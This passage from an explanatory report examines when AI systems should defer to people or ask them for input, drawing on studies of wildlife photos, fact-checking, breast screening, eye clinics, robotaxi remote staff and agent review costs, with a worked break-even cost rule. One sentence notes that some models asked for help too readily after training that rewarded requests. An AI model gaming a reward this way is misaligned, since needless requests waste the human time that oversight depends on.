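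A developer could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of turns, including those in which the agent didn't ask, and judge whether each one needed a question. This would give both recall and precision on real work. The reviewers would need to see how the task turned out, because a bad assumption can look reasonable when the agent makes it.

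## Do people do better on the cases passed to them?

Even if a system passes the right cases to people, deferral is worthwhile only if people judge those cases well. The deferral loss counts the person's errors on those cases, but few researchers have measured these errors directly. Most studies of learning to defer use simulated experts or stored answers from people who didn't know a machine had passed them the case.

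A difference of a few percentage points in the specialist's error rate can decide whether deferral is worthwhile. In the running example, deferring the 100 photographs of rare lesions saves 500 units if the specialist gets only three wrong. If the specialist gets eight wrong when the photographs come from a system, deferring them saves nothing, and nobody could tell this from old records showing a 3% error rate. The specialist might also concentrate harder on those photographs and make fewer errors than the old records would lead us to expect.

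### Telling people about the deferral

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's accuracy depends on what they know about the deferral. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Wind and heat also trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten photographs are empty.

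The system gave each photograph a score for how likely it was to contain an animal, and deferred if the score fell between two thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within a limit on deferrals, and settled on deferring 1% of photographs. On the data used to choose the thresholds, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the system 97.2%. Always picking whichever of the two was right would have given 99.4%, so there was some room for the two together to do better than either alone.

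The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. The set contained equal numbers of photographs in which the system had correctly reported an animal, missed an animal, correctly reported no animal, and reported an animal that wasn't there. The system's accuracy on the set was therefore 50% by design. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

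| What the message revealed | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the system's output | 58.4% |
| That the system had deferred | 61.9% |
| The system's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

The last two figures follow from the pooled averages in the paper. Telling people about the deferral and hiding the prediction worked best, 3.5 points better than telling them nothing. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture, but the study didn't record how long people took.

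Seeing the system's prediction did more harm than good. Showing people only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the system was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the system was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People already tended to agree with the system when it was right, so a correct prediction changed fewer answers than a wrong one. They were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure.

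The balanced set affects this result. If the system is right on a share *m* of the deferred photographs, and the two effects stay the same, showing the prediction changes accuracy by

5.1*m* − 8.7(1 − *m*) percentage points

This is positive when *m* is above about 63%. A calibrated system is right only about half the time when its scores are near 0.5, so hiding its prediction makes sense. Showing the prediction might be better if the system is right on 80% of the cases it defers.

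People did worse on the photographs that the system got wrong. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is close to guessing.

Most participants had only brief training and received a flat fee. Two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs also took the test, and both did better when told that the AI had deferred, though their results differed in other ways. The researchers don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

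### When most deferred cases are alike

A system also affects people's accuracy through the mix of cases it passes on. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of rare cases. One method was a plain confidence threshold, and the other two took the person's accuracy into account. In the chest X-ray dataset they used, 3.21% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred 10% of the test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. This is reasonable if the system is bad at rare cases, but it can leave people with a long run of similar ones.

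To test how such a run affects people, the researchers asked 226 participants to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The groups saw pictures from the same collection, but in different proportions.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |
| 10% | 79% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind they saw most. Overall accuracy was about 10 points lower in the uneven groups because most of their pictures were of the kind they judged badly. When the analysis gave both kinds equal weight, the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

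This is the opposite of what we would expect from research on visual search. People tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants instead expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, as a student might after choosing "C" five times in a row. In the uneven groups, the longer a run had lasted, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers don't consider it conclusive.

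The participants received no feedback, and the researchers had removed unclear pictures, which a real system would be especially likely to defer. Radiologists also know that most of the scans they read are normal, so they may be less surprised by a long run of the same answer. As one remedy, Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that the mix may be uneven. A clinic could add this warning to the message saying that the system has deferred, but it would need to test the wording, because telling people that most cases are harmless might make them miss the others.

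Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hemmer and others in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones.

### Fact-checking with an AI's estimate

Telling people how sure the system is gives them more information than a prediction alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studied this with a fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements taken from Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of a $20 prize. They also saw a calibrated estimate, *x*, of the probability that the statement was true, generated by GPT-4o without internet access.

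Let *V(x)* be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing the estimate *x*. Simply following the estimate would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If only accuracy matters, a person should decide when

*V(x)* > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and the AI should decide otherwise. This is the rule for learning to defer, but with the person's accuracy measured while they are using the AI's estimate.

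People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI would have been right 50% of the time. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the AI.

People gave the AI's estimate too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers calculated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while making people trust the AI's estimate appropriately would add only 0.1. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 1 than on one with an estimate of 0.5. This only modestly affected the quality of their own judgements.

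Specialists may respond differently. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI but weren't overconfident in their own readings.

In the second stage, new participants made 80,000 judgements under five policies. The table shows four of those policies, plus the calculated accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
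|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

The last policy is the one the first stage had identified as the best. It achieved complementarity, but was only 1.6 points better than the AI alone, and people had to decide almost half of the statements. Showing them the estimate on those statements added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. An estimate near 0.5 contains little information, so there was little to gain. Showing it also did no visible harm, whereas showing the predictions in the wildlife study did. This may be because a probability near 0.5 makes the AI's doubt obvious and the bare label "animal" doesn't. The fifth policy had people decide every statement, but showed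 them one of three values instead of the exact estimate. Accuracy was 72.5%, about the same as with the exact estimate.

This experiment also directly measured how badly stored answers can mislead. Among the statements that the AI rated as probably false, people who didn't see its estimate were right 61% of the time, while those who received the simplified estimate were right 73% of the time. A designer who relied on the first figure would have seriously underestimated the second group. The first-stage measurements of *V(x)* were much better, predicting the accuracy of every policy to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without the estimate, who did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

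Agarwal and colleagues used the same measurements to predict how people would work with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made the final decision on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy may be higher, because in a sample of 20 of its apparent errors, 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels.

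### Breast screening

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although most show no cancer. An AI system can rate the cancer risk of each mammogram so that the low-risk ones get fewer readings.

The early evidence came from a simulation using old mammograms. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* used 4,463 cancers found at screening and about 100,000 normal examinations. On its own, the AI found a smaller share of the cancers than a radiologist did, by 2.6 percentage points, and raised more false alarms. When the AI decided only the clearest 63.0% of cases and left the rest to the radiologist, the pair found a larger share than the radiologist alone, also by 2.6 points, with fewer false alarms. But the radiologists' answers came from records, so the simulation assumed they would read the referred mammograms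 just as they had read them in an ordinary list.

Three large studies have since used AI sorting in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The third, a Spanish trial summarized by France's Institut national du cancer, applied both approaches to the mammograms of 31,301 women.

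| Study | Who read the low-risk mammograms | Change in cancers found | Change in radiologists' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two radiologists | 17.6% more | No comparison with standard reading |
| Sweden | One radiologist | 29% more | 44% less |
| Spain | Nobody | Over 15% more | 63.6% less |

The Swedish figures come from AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, and the Spanish figure for cancers found comes from Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

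In the German study, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the mammogram and how the AI had rated it, but other differences may remain because the examinations were not randomly assigned. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same share of women for more tests.

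Much of that gain probably came from a safety net in the software rather than from better reading of difficult mammograms. The safety net alerted radiologists after they had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal. Radiologists who accepted these alerts found 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, although the second reader might have found some of them anyway. Unlike the predictions in the wildlife study, the alert couldn't influence the radiologist's first judgement, because it came afterwards.

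Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI rated normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under standard reading, and 15.0% fewer women would have been called back. In the AI group, 20 of the 1,679 cancers would have gone undetected because the AI had rated the mammogram normal. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms the same way if they had received no easy ones.

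The Swedish trial gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. It also tracked interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds because the last screening missed them or they were not yet visible. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction. But the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure. Screening with AI detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5%, compared with 73.8%), and the rate of false alarms among healthy women was equally low.

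The AI in the Swedish trial also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, so the results don't separate the effect of sorting from that of this help. The trial covered one country and one screening round, and less experienced radiologists might get different results (AJMC, 2026).

The Spanish trial is the closest to deferral. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of examinations, as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because the trial applied both approaches to the same women, differences between groups of women can't explain the results. But Radiology Business reports that the AI approach called back around 14% more women, which may account for some of the extra cancers found. Finding cancers that both approaches missed would require following the women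 for longer.

Sorting may change how well radiologists read, because it makes cancer more common among the mammograms they receive. If 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI places nearly all of them in the riskiest 30%, radiologists see about 20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Pesenti and colleagues cite evidence of the prevalence effect in breast screening, so radiologists may miss fewer cancers when cancers are more common. They may also become more willing to call women back. The Spanish results fit this explanation, but help from the AI could have produced the same pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having radiologists read the same high-risk mammograms without AI support, either in an ordinary list or in a list of only high-risk ones.

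### Measuring the effect of deferral

An operator also needs to know whether deferral is working in its own system. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what would have happened without it. Let *T*(1) be 1 if the person's answer to a case is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *T*(0) be the same for the system's answer. The effect of deferring that case is

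*T*(1) − *T*(0)

If the operator can still run the system on deferred cases and later learns the right answers, it can calculate people's accuracy minus the system's on those cases. Multiplying this difference by the share of cases deferred gives the improvement in overall accuracy. For example, if people are 20 points more accurate than the system on the deferred cases, and the system defers 10% of cases, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. A large benefit on the deferred cases can therefore look small when measured by overall accuracy.

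Palomba and colleagues applied this to datasets with stored human answers. When the best method for each dataset deferred 10% of cases, people were more accurate than the system by 26.5 points on the deferred everyday photographs and 29.5 points on the deferred tweets. Deferral had no clear benefit on galaxies. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases improved accuracy on the deferred ones by 20.9 points on average. The gain was 26.2 points for men, but for women it was smaller and could have been due to chance. An operator should therefore check the effect for different groups of patients as well as the average.

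Sometimes the operator has only one answer per case, because the system doesn't produce or disclose an answer when it defers. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases close to the deferral threshold on either side. Suppose the system scores each case for how much a person would help, and defers at 0.70 or above. Cases that score 0.69 and 0.71 should be very similar, but the system answers the first and a person answers the second. If 80% of answers are right just below the threshold and 88% are right just above it, deferring improves accuracy by about 8 percentage points for cases near the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the penalty for consulting the person.

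The method requires the right answer for cases on both sides of the threshold, which a clinic often lacks for moles it judged harmless. The difficulty of cases must also change smoothly around the threshold. The method uses only cases near the threshold, so it needs a lot of data, and most of the estimates on the real datasets were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Those results use stored human answers, so they leave out any change in how people behave when they know that a system has deferred. In a live system, the comparison would include any such change, because every human answer would come from someone who had received a deferred case. But the analysis also assumes that a person's accuracy on one case doesn't depend on which other cases they receive, and the galaxy experiment suggests that it does. Moving the threshold changes the mix of cases people receive, so the benefit estimated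 at the old threshold may not hold at the new one. A clinic could check this by using different thresholds in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the accuracy of all its decisions.

### Supplying input compared with deciding

None of these experiments or trials compares people who supply input with people who decide the same cases. The closest evidence is a calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, which combined participants' stated probabilities with the AI's estimates to make the best possible decision on each statement. This gave 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the best policy in which either the AI or a person decided. In this task, a system that asked for people's opinions but made every decision itself would have gained almost nothing over that policy.

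The calculation isn't a full test of requests for input, because the participants gave their probabilities while making the decision themselves. They might have put in less effort if a system had asked only for their opinion. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that people might exaggerate their opinions to influence the result. In addition, the participants gave only an opinion on whether the statement was true. Richer input might help more, as it did in the chest X-ray experiment by Pugnana and colleagues.

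A direct test would randomly assign deferred cases to two groups of specialists. One group would make the final decision, and the other would answer a question from the system, which would then decide. If accuracy is around 75% and the judgements are independent, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,200 judgements in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points, as in the fact-checking calculation, would take more than 180,000 in each.

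## Is a request cheaper than deferral?

Answering a question or retaking a photograph usually takes less effort than making the whole decision. But if the request fails, the system has to defer anyway, and people do both jobs. Whether asking first is better than deferring immediately depends on how often requests work and how many extra mistakes the system makes when it makes the decision itself.

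### A break-even rule

The rule below is simple arithmetic on the running example's invented prices, not a published result. Suppose a system would otherwise defer a blurred photograph. It asks for a retake, which costs *R*. With probability *p*, the retake resolves the case and the system decides. Otherwise the specialist reads the photograph, which costs *D*. Let *M*(system) be the average cost of the system's mistakes after a successful retake, and *M*(specialist) the average cost of the specialist's mistakes. Then

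cost of deferring at once = *D* + *M*(specialist)

cost of asking first = *R* + *p* · *M*(system) + (1 − *p*) · (*D* + *M*(specialist))

Asking first is cheaper when

*R* < *p* · [*D* − (*M*(system) − *M*(specialist))]

The square bracket is the saving from a successful request, which equals the cost of a deferral minus the cost of the extra mistakes from letting the system decide. In the running example, a retake costs 1 unit, a reading costs 10, the system's mistakes cost 4 and the specialist's cost 2. A successful retake therefore saves 8 units, and asking first has a lower expected cost when *p* exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%.

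| Policy | Retake | Specialist's time | Mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer at once | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Ask first, *p* = 60% | 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Ask first, *p* = 25% | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Ask first, *p* = 10% | 1 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 12.2 |

In the British melanoma trial, about one request in four let the nurse settle a concern remotely, which is close to the 25% row. At that rate, asking first saves only 1 unit in 12.

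Mistakes become more common as retakes succeed more often, because the system then decides more of the cases. Whether asking first saves anything therefore depends on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake cost 500 units instead of 100, the extra mistakes would cost 10 units per successful retake, the same as a reading, so asking first would never be cheaper, however often retakes worked. If the system matched the specialist's 2% error rate after a good retake, asking first would be cheaper at any *p* above 10%, whatever a mistake cost.

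### Cheaper requests, more people involved

Because a request costs less than deferral, it is also worth involving a person in more cases. When deferral is the only option, the system should involve a person if its chance of error exceeds 12%. If a retake has a 60% chance of working, asking first costs 8.2 units on average, which lowers the threshold to 8.2%.

Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 photographs, the system's chance of error is above 12% on 100 and between 8.2% and 12% on another 80, where it averages 10%. The table compares the two policies on those 180 photographs.

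| | Deferral only | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that involve a person | 100 | 180 |
| Specialist readings | 100 | 72 |
| Human time, in units | 1,000 | 900 |
| Expected mistakes | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Total cost, in units | 2,000 | 1,476 |

Asking first is better overall, but it does worse on the 100 photographs that the specialist would have read anyway, where expected mistakes rise from 2 to 3.2. On the other 80, which the system would have decided alone, expected mistakes fall from 8 to about 2.6. The specialist reads 28 fewer photographs, but patients retake 180.

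The saving in human time is also easy to lose. Each case that starts with a request takes 5 units of human time on average, half as much as a reading. If requests more than double the number of cases that involve a person, total human time goes up. For example, with 150 photographs in the middle group instead of 80, it would rise from 1,000 units to 1,250, and the specialist would still have 100 to read. A system that asks too readily, as some models did after training that rewarded requests, could lose the saving in the same way.

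An escalation budget that counts cases can also prevent requests that take little human time. Under a budget of 10%, the clinic in the table could defer 100 photographs but couldn't request 180 retakes, even though the retakes would take less human time in total. A budget in minutes would avoid this, with separate limits for patients and specialists because a patient's spare minute doesn't reduce a dermatologist's workload.

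### Failures, waiting and second attempts

The rule assumes that the system can tell whether a retake has worked. If the system accepts another blurred picture, it errs on about 20% of such cases instead of 4%. The rule also assumes that every photograph has the same chance of a successful retake, but a mole on the forearm is much easier to photograph than one on the back.

The calculation also assumes that the specialist is equally accurate on the photographs that a retake would fix and on the rest. Suppose instead that the specialist errs on 1% of the fixable ones and 3.5% of the others, which still averages 2% when *p* is 60%. The total for asking first then rises from 8.2 units to 8.8, because the system takes over the cases on which the specialist is more accurate.

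Delay can matter more than any of this. Suppose each day of delay costs 1 unit, a patient takes three days to send a new photograph, and the specialist takes one day to read it. The request then costs 4 units and the deferral 11, so asking first is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 44%, well above the success rate in the melanoma trial. If the phone instead checks the photograph immediately, so the patient can retake it on the spot, and the specialist has a five-day queue, the break-even point falls to about 8%. Whether the same request is worthwhile can therefore depend on the clinic's delays. A patient whose retake fails waits for both the new photograph and the specialist.

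A second request should meet the same test as the first, but with a lower value of *p*, because a failure is evidence that the patient can't take a better picture. Suppose two-thirds of patients can take a sharp photograph 90% of the time, and the rest never can. The first request works 60% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next one works is only 15%, just above the break-even point of 12.5%. After two failures, it is below 2%. The system should ask twice at most, and even a small penalty for waiting would limit it to one request.

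### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In practice, the burden of a failed request often falls on someone other than the specialist whose time the system is trying to save. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied this in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, through observation and interviews with nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used an AI system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the researchers visited regularly over eight months, and their study was one of the first published on a deep learning system used in patient care.

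NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, a summary of the fieldwork, reports that staff were frustrated when poor lighting led to photographs that nobody could grade. Network faults delayed screening and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments. The researchers also heard concerns about the time, money and travel the process might require of patients.

These findings affect every term in the rule. Poor lighting affects every photograph taken in the room, so a retake there will probably fail too. This lowers *p* for every patient, and fixing the lights would help more than repeated retakes. Slow connections raise *R* because the nurse and patient have to wait to learn whether the photograph is good enough.

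*D* depends on whether the clinic sends the photograph or the patient to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues describe how, before the AI system was introduced, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. If a clinic instead refers the patient whenever the system can't grade a photograph, *D* includes the journey and perhaps a day's lost wages. If *D* is 50 units for such a referral, a retake would be worth requesting even if it worked only one time in 48. But if an ophthalmologist could have read the original photograph, sending it might be better than either retaking it or referring the patient.

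The study is now old, and newer systems may handle poor photographs better, but they wouldn't fix a clinic's lighting or internet connection. Observation and interviews are a good way to find such problems but don't quantify them, so the rule's terms would still need to be measured in each clinic.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxi companies rely on a small remote staff to support thousands of vehicles, so they have a strong reason to keep each request short. When a driverless car encounters something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, a remote worker could take over the driving, which would be a deferral. At most companies, the worker instead answers a question or suggests a path, and the car decides whether and how to act on the advice.

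Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, was one of seven companies that described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Its remote staff can give only information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway.

Two of the other companies described what happens after a failed request. Motional may send field staff to a stopped car when remote advice doesn't solve the problem. Tesla lets its remote staff drive the car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, partly to avoid waiting for somebody to reach it. Both companies follow the order in the rule, starting with a request that takes little effort and moving to an intervention that takes more if the request fails.

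*Advice, not control*, from Waymo, the largest US operator, reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents' on-duty time came to at most about 106 seconds per ride, including time spent waiting for requests and the work of a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police. Answering questions therefore takes far less human time than driving the cars would.

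These figures may already be out of date. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that by June Waymo had 3,500 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Dividing the new fleet by the old number of agents would be misleading, because Waymo expects staffing to change as its cars request help less often per mile.

### Few staff, but perhaps many questions

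A low ratio of remote staff to cars doesn't show that the cars rarely request help. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats Waymo's low ratio as evidence that its system handles the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule.

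The published ratio shows that people spend little time on each vehicle, but not how often each vehicle requests help, which could be several times an hour or once a week. If a request took an agent ten seconds (a hypothetical figure), seventy agents working without a pause could answer about 25,000 requests an hour, or eight for every vehicle in the fleet.

Only the companies know which is closer to the truth. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and follow-up questions. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The reasons for Motional's requests have therefore changed, but the total number could have risen or fallen.

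Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from a request to the agent's advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review. The average delays that companies reported imply a transmission round trip of about half a second or less, so most of the wait comes from finding an agent and the agent reading the scene.

Waymo also explained that its cars may ask even when they can confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. We would expect this from the break-even rule when requests take little time or effort. Requests made when the car could manage alone aren't necessarily wasteful, since an extra opinion can make driving safer. But they make *p* hard to interpret, because a request that ends well may not have needed a person.

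The few seconds an agent spends on an answer also understate the cost, because the company pays agents while they wait. If agents were busy a quarter of the time, each ten-second answer would use 40 seconds of paid time. The company also needs enough staff for days when many cars need help at once, and average handling times are a poor guide to how many that is. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote worker at Pony.ai who spent several hours checking stopped cars and calling passengers during a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025.

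Remote agents are also only a small part of the workforce behind a robotaxi. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, cleaners, electricians and security staff, among others. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports research suggesting that robotaxis redistribute work across roles. Counting only remote agents would therefore exaggerate how much human work the cars save overall, but it is still the right way to measure how much human work a request takes.

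### When the answer is wrong

A retake can fail, but a sharp photograph doesn't usually mislead the system the way a person's wrong answer can. The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. According to his office, however, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

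One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the rule has to count mistakes the request causes. Suppose the running example's system asks the patient a question instead of requesting a retake, and misleading answers raise its error rate on the resolved cases from 4% to 7%. A successful request then saves 5 units instead of 8, and the break-even point rises from 12.5% to 20%. At an error rate of 12%, a successful request would save nothing.

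Quick answers may be wrong more often, so companies shouldn't aim only to minimize handling time. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time.

The time a request takes also includes the time spent carrying it out. In the ultrasound tests by Lenning and colleagues, for example, following the AI's guidance added about a minute to a novice's heart scan. A timing study should therefore measure from when the system interrupts the person until it has the input it needs.

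### Reliability, review and cost together

The cost of deferral also depends on how well a system chooses what to defer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for comparing AI agents on this basis, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). The method searches for the cheapest way to use an agent while meeting a chosen level of reliability, counting the costs of both running the agent and human review.

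For an agent that finishes its work and then either keeps the case or sends it to a person, the method uses two formulas. Let *c* be coverage, *a* the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *h* the reviewer's accuracy on the rest. Then

reliability = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *h*

cost per case = cost of running the agent + (1 − *c*) · cost of a review

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the systems had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and cases with low scores went to review. The researchers chose each confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed at a target of 76% if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

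| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| AUROC of the confidence score | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Share of cases reviewed | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two models were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the running example's 10 units per review, better confidence scores would save almost 1 unit per case, which is nearly the cost of requesting a retake for every case.

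Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, however. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy without review, and Qwen's confidence score was better, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen gave many cases the same score, so the nearest available threshold sent far more of them to review than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

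Low review rates also need testing on new cases. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, so it failed. With a larger safety margin it would have passed, but 32% of cases would have needed review.

No clinician reviewed the cases, so the most important number in these calculations is an assumption that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. The researchers also left the cost of a review for the user to set. The results therefore show how many cases each agent would defer, but not how long reviewers would take or how accurate they would be. The assumed accuracy also limits how reliable any system can be. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review, because the researchers aimed five points above each target, which in this case equaled the reviewers' assumed accuracy.

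READY can accommodate requests for more evidence, but the researchers left testing them to future work. Such tests take more effort because a request changes what the agent does next, so researchers have to run or simulate the agent again for each policy. When review happens after the agent has finished, they can run the agent once and try many thresholds on the saved results.

The break-even rule suggests that such a test should measure how often a question resolves a case and how accurate the model is afterwards. Sonnet 5's figures imply that it was right on about 84% of the cases it kept. We can again count a question as 1 unit, a review as 10 and a mistake as 100. If Sonnet 5 did equally well after asking a clinician one question, each resolved case would avoid a 10-unit review but add an average of 6 units in mistakes, compared with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. Questions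 would therefore have to resolve more than 25% of cases to be worthwhile. If it were right only 80% of the time after asking, the extra mistakes would cancel out the avoided review, and no success rate would be high enough.

### What has been measured

The evidence fills in different parts of the rule for different tasks.

| Quantity | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a request works, *p* | About 26% in the British melanoma trial | The rate when an AI system asks and then decides |
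| Price of a request, *R* | "A matter of seconds" for Waymo's agents | An exact time, including standby and interruption |
| Price of a deferral, *D* | Share of cases reviewed, from READY | Reviewers' time and pay |
| Extra mistakes, *M*(system) − *M*(specialist) | Agents' errors on cases they kept, from READY | The system's errors after a request and a person's errors on the same cases |
| Waiting | Delays and rescheduled appointments in Thailand | A price for the delay |

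None of these sources reports all of these figures for a single task. The most serious gap is the lack of data on extra mistakes, because a request that saves 9 units of human time can still be the wrong choice if the system then makes a worse decision than the person would have.

Companies already have some of the missing figures. Waymo tracks how often its cars request help, by city and time of day, and how long agents take to answer. Motional assesses its staff on how often their assistance succeeds and how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Those records would supply *p* and much of *R*. To estimate *D*, the companies would also have to report what happens after a request fails, such as how long a stopped car blocks the road until someone comes to move it.

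## What happens when many requests reach one person?

The break-even rule treats each request as if the person had nothing else to do. When several agents share one person, answering one request delays the others in the queue, and waiting times grow much faster than the number of requests. Suppose a specialist spends an average of five minutes on each request, and both arrivals and answering times vary at random. The textbook formula for a single queue gives an average wait of 5 minutes when six requests arrive per hour, 25 minutes at ten per hour and 55 minutes at eleven.

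Agents also break up the day of the person supervising them. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. The participants found it hard to predict how long an agent would take. Ten often watched the agent work in case it made a mistake, which felt like wasted time. Eleven reported switching to other work, which often held their attention for longer than they intended. A study that measured only the time spent answering agents would miss both effects.

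### Searching, asking and working

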